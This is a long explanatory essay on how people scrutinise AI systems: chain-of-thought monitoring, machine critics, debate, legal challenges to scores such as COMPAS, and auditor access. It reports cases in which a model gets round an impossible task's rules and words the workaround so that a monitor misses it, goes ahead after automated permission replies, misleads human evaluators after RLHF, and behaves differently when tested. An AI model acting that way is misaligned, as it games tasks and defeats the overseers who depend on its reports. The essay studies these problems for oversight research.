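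A model's chain of thought is better evidence of complicated misconduct, such as planning a sabotage, than of simple influences. A surname, for example, can lower an applicant's score without any intermediate reasoning. An applicant who suspects this will learn more from an auditor who changes the surname and compares the scores than from asking the model for its reasons.

### Readable for how long

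Korbak and his co-authors, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that people should use models' chains of thought as one safeguard among several while the chains remain readable. Models that cheat in training have often revealed it in their chains, with phrases like "Let's hack". But Korbak's group calls this opportunity fragile. If developers reward chains for looking harmless, the chains may come to look harmless even when the model misbehaves. Longer training that rewards only final answers could make the text drift away from ordinary English, and new designs could let models reason at length without writing their reasoning down.

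OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) offered some reassurance. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it observes. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's chains of thought did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Longer chains were easier to monitor, and training reduced monitorability only slightly, if at all, in the two large training runs that OpenAI checked.

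Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reported that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. OpenAI scores monitors with a measure that amounts to

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Astra's chains scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs, and some are empty or nearly so. At greater lengths the gap mostly closes.

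In two sets of tests it did not. In one, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions while the chain gave a seemingly independent reason, much as in Turpin's experiment three years earlier. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

Astra can also do far more without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. That weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI had found that earlier models struggled to do this, even when told that someone was monitoring them.

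OpenAI points out that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. These points are good reasons not to panic about Astra, but they do not make its chains of thought more informative.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a further worry about Astra's looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. By the earlier arithmetic, four passes through 100 layers would allow 400 steps before the model had to write anything. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chains of thought. Several experts who spoke to Fortune were more concerned that competitors would copy the technique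 and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### Which chains outsiders may read

Most people never see the raw text of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's documentation says that its customers get at most a summary, and on many models they get nothing unless they ask. Google also replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a member of the Gemini team answered complaints by saying that access to the raw text could become "a critical requirement" as models do more in their reasoning. *What is reasoning* notes that open-weight models do show their raw reasoning.

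A critic who reads a summary of a model's reasoning must also trust the program that wrote the summary, which may leave out the sentence that matters. But raw chains of thought are hard to read. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem, and that most users cannot understand such text.

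Users who see only a model's answer usually learn less about what influenced it than those who can also read its chain of thought. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of answers. OpenAI found that asking models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy" helped a monitor that could read the new chain of thought, but helped much less if the monitor saw only the reply. Such questions are therefore most useful to people who can already read the model's reasoning.

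A few outside evaluators get more access. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had three days with Astra and could read its chains of thought on two of them. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. The AI Security Institute watched Astra attempt simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, its raw chain of thought showed that it had recognised the replies as automated, which a log of its actions could not have shown.

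OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests for others to run, but outsiders can apply them fully only to models whose chains of thought they can read. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show these chains to everyone. Doing so could help users spot problems, but it would also put companies under pressure to train models to produce chains that look respectable.

### Models that write critiques

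A reviewer who cannot find the flaw in a long document may still recognise it when someone points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to write short criticisms of summaries, including some summaries that people had written to mislead. Reviewers who saw the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. The team's measurements also suggested that a model may have information about a flaw that it cannot, or at least does not, put into words.

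OpenAI applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To get training examples with known answers, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code and write the review a sharp colleague would have given. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they mainly helped by rejecting bad criticism.

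By 2026 OpenAI was using machine critics on a scale that no human team could match. One monitor reviewed Astra and Sol on 54,218 simulated programming tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better. But its other tests show that monitors with access to everything are generally worse at catching Astra, so part of the difference may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

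### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two models should argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either. They hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a million numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The honest debater states the total of each half. The liar, whose grand total is different, must dispute at least one of these figures. They then divide the disputed half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number remains, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and the judge can look it up, having checked only 20 small sums along the way.

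A judge who can only check a written proof can settle the questions in a class that complexity theorists call NP. Irving and his co-authors showed that with perfect debaters the same judge could settle the questions in PSPACE, a class most experts believe is far larger. PSPACE includes questions about who wins certain games, where a full proof would have to cover a vast number of possible moves.

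In their much more modest experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76 per cent, compared with 48 per cent without help.

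Results from 2025 are encouraging but uneven. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about Covid-19. Hearing two models argue opposite sides made people about 10 per cent more accurate than hearing a single adviser, though debate helped those with mainstream views more than sceptics. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how well a series of increasingly strong overseers could supervise a system much stronger than the first overseer. With the same gap in chess, the stronger player would take about 91 per cent of the points. The researchers estimated the chance of successful oversight at 52 per cent in a debate game but 10 per cent in a game of finding backdoors in code.

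### When checking is no easier than producing

Critiques and debate are both based on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. For the same reason, mathematicians were able to check OpenAI's proofs without knowing how the model had found them.

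Criticism is easier to check when it identifies a specific fault. A reviewer can verify a reported bug in a minute, but checking a claim that the code has no bugs may take as much work as writing the code. If a machine critic reports no faults, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are none, for the same reason that a clean test record is. Some outputs also can't be checked quickly. Nobody can confirm now that a ten-year economic plan will work, however clearly its author sets out the steps.

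In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano described a subtler weakness of debate. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. In the example of the million numbers, the honest debater could always calculate the subtotals. If she could not, she might be sure the total was wrong and still have nothing to show the judge. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras devised a form of debate meant to avoid this problem. Their proof requires that the answer not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities the debaters assign to each step, which may not be true of many real arguments.

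### Black boxes judging black boxes

A machine critic may be as opaque as the system it criticises, but this matters less when it identifies a specific problem that people can check. If CriticGPT reports that a function fails on an empty list, a programmer can run the function on one without knowing how CriticGPT arrived at the suggestion. Opacity is a much stronger objection to a critic that only gives a score or approves an output, because people then have to trust its judgement as a whole.

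Machine critics may also share the flaws of the models they judge, because models learn from much of the same text and developers often train one on another's output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a second person's would be. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the critic tools, such as a program that runs code, or information that the first model lacked. Debate also gives one model a reason to attack a false assumption that both share, but only if it can recognise that the assumption is false.

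In one case from the Astra tests, a monitor missed that Astra had found a way round the rules of an impossible programming task. Astra's chain of thought often described the workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write more plainly that it was bypassing the constraint, and the monitor caught it more easily. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but a euphemism can mislead a monitor with or without intent.

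### Winning the judge without being right

A persuasive system may also convince a human judge when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards based on human approval and gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made people approve of the answers more often but did not make them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

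In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research the topics and could win up to £1,000. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than these debaters did. The models were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

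The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Accuracy seems to have mattered little. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that somebody had lied or made things up.

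The listeners in this experiment were discussing policy, where there is often no correct answer, rather than judging a model's work, and they heard from one side only. In a debate, an equally fluent opponent can point out false claims. Khan and colleagues found that making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that skill helps the side with the truth more. But in their study, software had verified the quotations the judges saw, and a story settled the correct answer. Hackenburg and colleagues' results give a good reason to limit the length of arguments and to verify claims before a judge reads them, though both precautions sacrifice some of the speed that made machine critics attractive.

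### Whether the criticism is still human

A person can criticise a system for a fault they did not find themselves. Kellin Pelrine learned of KataGo's weakness from another program's games, but once he understood it, he surely had a criticism of KataGo. The same applies to reviewers who confirm a bug that CriticGPT flagged.

A monitor's verdict is harder to describe as human criticism when nobody looks at the evidence. People chose the standard and built the monitor, but no person has judged that the system fell short in this case. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra pages staff who can stop the work. Michie's demand that a machine's decisions be refutable is a fair test of what those staff are doing. An engineer who can follow the evidence behind an alert and say what would show it to be mistaken is using the monitor as an instrument. If she gets more alerts than she can read and stops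 whatever the monitor flags, the judgement is the monitor's.

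## Challenges by the people a decision affects

An engineer at OpenAI who receives an alert about a model can examine the evidence and stop the work. A person who is refused a loan or given a longer sentence because of a score has far less evidence to work with. They have only one decision to examine, no budget for testing and usually a deadline. Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who can change it. It is an old legal practice, but courts in America and Europe have had to work out how it applies to scores that people cannot or will not explain.

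### What a challenge needs

*Challenging the Machine*, a report on government AI from Stanford's CISAC, describes contestability as a person's right to know why the government is making a decision, with an opportunity to challenge it in a way that suits her capacities. In practice, she needs notice that a machine was involved, enough information to identify an error, time to challenge the decision, and a person with the authority to reverse it.

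People often aren't even told what they would need to know to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. The applications included personality tests, and Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result (Vredenburgh 2022, *The Right to Explanation*). Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. Had his friend not told him his score, he would not have known what to complain about. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that deals with discrimination at work, which Behm might not have known how to do himself.

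To challenge a decision, a person needs a reason she can answer. An applicant who is told that she missed a payment in March can dispute it with a bank statement, but she has nothing to dispute if she is told only that her score was too low. She also needs to reach somebody who can act on her answer. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received letters refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". A state senator complained that people could once ring a caseworker and find out which paper or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call.

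### The case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and later execute without ever telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know, or show that anyone has misapplied them. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

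Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. It is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only burdens that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear. Vredenburgh argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. Her argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as machines. *Explanation and agency* (2022) also treats machines as no special case, and derives the right to explanation from a more general right to have choices explained when they significantly affect us and we do not understand them.

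The most disputable premise is that people need explanations and not just evidence of unfairness. Behm complained without ever receiving an explanation, because the word "red" was enough. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position would not have complained. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one. She needs to hear why the employer thought the score relevant. This reply is fair, although Behm's father, who knew the law, made up for the missing explanation. Vredenburgh herself concludes that people should have free experts and advocates to help them.

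Vredenburgh answers the problem of cost by arguing that decision-makers need to explain only the general rules, not every detail of each case. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights and claims benefits for the other 13. The program would record her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income, and send her a demand for repayment. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing anything more about their own cases. The example suits her argument rather well because the rule was a single division, but a learned system may have no rule that anyone can state so briefly.

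### The case for a right to contest

The main objection to relying on a right to explanation, which Vredenburgh accepts, is that a bank could explain a refusal perfectly and then refuse again. Someone whose benefits have been stopped by the state can't use an explanation to get them back unless she can appeal. But a right of appeal is also of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for one.

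*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge the decision itself. It models this right on due process, the American constitutional principle that the government must follow a fair procedure before it deprives anyone of life, liberty or property. Proposals for regulating AI in the United States had concentrated on checking whole systems in advance. Such checks may well reduce errors, but anyone the system still wrongs needs a way to object.

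Kaminski and Urban sort schemes for challenging decisions by whether they set precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they offer only a procedure or also some substantive protection. American law on credit card bills, for example, sets precise rules and offers substantive protection. A cardholder has 60 days to report an error in writing, the company must normally settle the matter within 90 days, and she need not pay the disputed amount in the meantime. She can object to a charge without knowing how it got onto her bill, because the company has the records and must investigate.

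According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a good reason not to let officials overrule scores on a hunch, but a weaker reason to refuse review when an applicant shows that a lender has confused her with somebody of the same name. Whoever corrects the record does not need better judgement than the system, because the applicant has supplied a fact that it lacked.

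*Shaping Our Tools*, a 2020 chapter, recommends designing systems so that professionals can question predictions as they use them. It also points out that a learned system may treat the same person differently at different times. If a lender replaces its model before an appeal begins, nobody may be able to reproduce the original decision unless the lender has kept the old model and the data it used.

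### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis was the Wisconsin defendant who challenged his COMPAS score. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing rated him high risk on all three COMPAS scales. It also stated that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The judge nevertheless listed the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

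In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He also objected to being judged by the behaviour of a group and to the score's use of his sex. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could see the score and the 21 questions and answers listed with it, including how often the police had arrested him. The judge had the same copy, and Loomis could argue from other facts that the score was wrong.

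This reasoning is mistaken because a person can check the inputs without being able to check the result. Loomis could confirm that the police had arrested him 12 times, but he could not check how much those arrests added to his score, or whether they should have added anything. Similarly, an applicant to the toy lender would know her income and missed payments but not the weight given to either.

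The court did restrict the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Every report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about four things:

- The company treats the way it weighs the factors as a secret.
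- The score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

These warnings are sensible, but they only give a judge reason to trust the score less. The judge cannot tell from them whether the defendant's score is too high or too low.

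The trial judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and that he had used it to corroborate his other findings. A defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is hard to do against the judge's own account. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the ruling was unanimous and that the program's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, 2017).

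### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had more success with a similar complaint. From 2011, the city's school district rated many of them with software from the company SAS, which compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and rated teachers with scores below −2 "well below" average. Teachers scoring −2.01 and −1.99 would fall into different categories, although the difference between their scores was meaningless.

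The district set itself a target of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Their union and nine individual teachers sued in 2014. The evidence in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by a federal court in Texas, shows how little anyone could check:

- SAS kept its program secret from the district as well as from the teachers.
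- The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so.
- The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than a teacher would, could not reproduce the scores.
- The district would not correct a single mistaken score promptly, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change other people's ratings.

The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using drugs. A laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. The appeal court found the procedure unfair, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. The Houston teachers were in much the same position. A teacher facing dismissal is entitled to enough detail to show any error that may exist, but the Houston teachers had only a general description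 of the method and could not find an error by reading it.

The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge did not believe that any officer could freely ignore the score, given the official target. This largely explains why the case came out differently from Loomis's, in which, as the judge described it, the score did not determine the outcome. The district also argued that the constitution did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while keeping the trade secrets protected.

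The teachers' victory was narrow. The court only allowed their claim about fair procedure to go to trial. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores were irrational, saying that governments may use "blunt tools". The judge also counted a score as accurate if the company's software had used the right data and followed its own method correctly, whether or not the method measured good teaching. The two sides settled that October. In its press release on the settlement, the AFT, the national teachers' union, said that in practice the district could no longer use such scores to dismiss teachers, because it had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

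### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights against private companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 22, nobody should be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

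Article 15 lets her ask whether such a decision took place and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) describes the controversy. The EU's Court of Justice has largely settled the question in two cases about credit scores.

In the first, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say which facts it used or how it weighted them. It argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws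 strongly on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, she would have no remedy, because only the bank would owe her an explanation, and it would not know how the score worked. The judge in Houston had likewise looked at how officials used a score in practice, not at who formally made the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed under the same law.

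Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company which does so must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law may not exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This is the most balanced of the three courts' approaches to secrecy. The Wisconsin and Texas courts both left the secret intact, though the first warned the judge and the second threatened to overturn the policy. The European approach, however, depends on an authority that can understand what the company hands over.

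The GDPR's protection is weaker if a bank employee really weighs the score against other evidence, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit and welfare benefits. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, but it may know as little about how the system works as the Houston school district did. Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed, so anyone who wants that must rely on other law.

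The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set August 2026 as the starting date for this right. The Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but applies to the same category of systems, so a lender might well argue that it does not have to answer such requests yet.

### When the maker does not know why

SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet, SAS and the maker of COMPAS would not disclose their methods. None of them said that it did not understand its own system, though the developer of a large neural network might have to say so. Taylor argues that the explanations people want from automated systems may be impossible to extract, and would rather judge the systems by their outcomes. But people who contest a decision ask for several things, some of which an organisation can provide without understanding its model.

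| What the person asks | Whether the owner of an opaque model can answer |
|---|---|
| Is the information about me correct? | Yes, by showing her the inputs |
| Did the system calculate my score properly? | Yes, if it has kept the model and lets an independent expert run it again |
| What would have changed the result? | Often, by trying different inputs, though there may be many answers |
| Why should that fact count against me? | Only if it knows which facts counted and can defend using them |

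A black box can easily meet the Houston standard, because the teachers needed to reproduce their scores and an expert can rerun a network without understanding it. If an organisation has deleted the version it used, nobody can rerun it, just as nobody could retest the urine samples that the laboratory destroyed.

A single counterfactual may not reveal the effect of a surname, so the law could let an applicant or her adviser resubmit her application with changes she chooses. This would give her a small part of an auditor's power without requiring the lender to reveal its model's weights.

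The hardest request to meet is for a justification. Suppose a bank's network marks down people who apply late at night, and nobody at the bank knew until a customer complained. The bank can report the correlation, but it never decided that applying late was a good reason to refuse anyone. Vredenburgh allows approximate explanations of complex systems that hand out benefits. If the stakes are high and a system imposes harms or decides on entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. This seems right for prison sentences but less clearly right for medical scans, where an accurate but opaque system may serve patients better than a readable one.

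To produce the approximate explanations, she suggests fitting a simpler set of rules to the opaque model. As Rudin objected, such rules must be wrong in some cases, so some applicants will receive decisions that contradict the rules the bank gives them. But even an unfaithful explanation, like a judge's stated reasons, could be useful to an applicant if the law held the bank to it. The bank would then have to give the loan to an applicant who qualified under its stated rules, or give a better reason for refusing.

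Most people would need help to contest a decision, and a right to contest is much less useful without it. Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States about software that the government uses to convict people, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed samples of DNA. The defenders struggled to find out how the programs had been developed and used, to get expert advice, and to persuade judges and jurors who tended to accept the results uncritically.

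### What a remedy is worth after the loss

The judge sentenced Loomis in 2013. By the time the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case, more than half of a six-year prison term would have passed, and no court could have given him those years back. The woman in the SCHUFA case asked about her score in 2018 and waited until the end of 2023 for a ruling on what the law meant.

According to Education Week (2017), Houston's school district counted the scores towards teachers' evaluations from the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16. It had stopped using them before the court ruled. The union's president identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All twelve had resigned, retired or moved to other posts without a formal hearing. The lawsuit asked the court to bar future use of the scores, not to award damages, so winning it would not have compensated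 these teachers.

Such cases can still help other people because, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes, a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many. After court challenges to the Australian welfare program, the government announced in 2020 that it would refund about A$721 million. Refunds are a fairly good remedy for people who were made to pay, but less so for those who borrowed or went without to do it.

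Delaying the loss often helps people more than speeding up the courts. The cardholder is better protected than Loomis mainly because she keeps her money while the company investigates. A welfare office could also keep paying benefits until it has heard an appeal, and a school district could wait before ending a contract. Delay is harder when people compete for something that only one of them can have. An employer may fill a vacancy in two weeks, but the GDPR gives it a month to answer an applicant's request for information.

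## What access to the inside adds

Seeing inside a system should make it easier to criticise, but how much easier depends on which parts the owner opens and whether the critic can understand them. The expert witness for the Houston teachers had far more access to the scoring software than any teacher would, and still could not reproduce the scores.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box tests, because these can miss rare faults and reveal little about their causes. Besides white-box access, they describe "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, code, training data and test results.

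| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Search efficiently for inputs that make the system fail |
| Activations | Check what information the model holds partway through its computation |
| Permission to fine-tune (train the model a little further) | See whether abilities that the developer suppressed come back |
| Documents and data | Trace a fault to a decision or a set of examples, and test what the developer left untested |

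Gradients mainly save time. Suppose an auditor wants to find a tiny change that makes a network misread a photograph. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Without gradients, the auditor can estimate the effect of each number by raising it slightly and running the network again. That takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original picture, and gives only the first step of the search. With white-box access, a single backward pass gives all the effects and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

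Gradients are harder to use on text, because nobody can change a word by 1 per cent. Researchers have found ways round this, and the inputs they discover often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Some inputs found using open-weight models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so outsiders can get part of the benefit without access to the model they are examining.

An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find out what it would do for a thief who stole its weights. Chatting with the model doesn't show this, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. The underlying ability often remains, though, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all the safeguards.

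Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects a chatbot of pandering to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, testing can only provide more conversations in which it did not pander. The auditor could instead train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activations, whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model has probably not kept the information and so cannot act on it. This is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than testing provides, though a more powerful classifier might succeed. Success would not prove pandering either, because a model can hold information without using it.

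Companies object that auditors might leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run computations on the company's own servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under a confidentiality agreement, as nuclear inspectors do.

### The case for starting outside

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because the same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave very differently. Someone who reads the data may suspect a bias but needs the finished model to confirm it. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, and auditors can run them before a system's release, on situations that have not yet come up. The same test works on different systems and stays usable when a developer changes a model's design.

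The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough, since it cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. One of their examples shows what seeing the training procedure can add. In about 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emotional "reaction" to a post five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public heard of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen this weighting in 2017 could at least have asked Facebook to justify it.

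The results of a black-box audit can differ from how a system behaves in practice, because some models recognise tests and behave differently during them. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the two are guaranteed to match, though the evidence from such models came after their paper.

Their more original point is about who has to prove what. New York City requires employers that screen applicants with software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, normally on records of past use. The rules ask for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't say what the auditor should presume. Suppose the standard allows a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' selection rates. The employer hands over records of 50 applicants from each group, and the software selected 30 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other. The standard error of the 10-point gap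 is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6 points. An auditor who presumes that the software complies cannot reject that presumption, because the gap exceeds the limit by less than one standard error. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the standard error would be 0.86 points and the same gap would be a clear breach. The employer therefore does better by handing over fewer records. If the auditor presumes a breach instead, the employer has to supply the evidence that refutes it, and has a reason to open the system without being forced to.

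### How researchers read a network

A list of activations is no use to a critic until somebody connects the numbers with something people recognise. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, look for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something, such as the text being in French. The simplest tool is a probe, a weighted sum like the toy lender's, with activations in place of the applicant's details:

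score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers set the weights using texts they have already labelled as French or not French. A high score on a new text then suggests that the feature is present.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second and much simpler network, can pick out features that nobody specified. It learns a large stock of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each set of activations a as a sum of a few of them, in amounts f₁, f₂ and so on. Training minimises

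|a − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. A person, or more often another model, then reads the passages where a pattern is strong and gives the pattern a name, which may be wrong.

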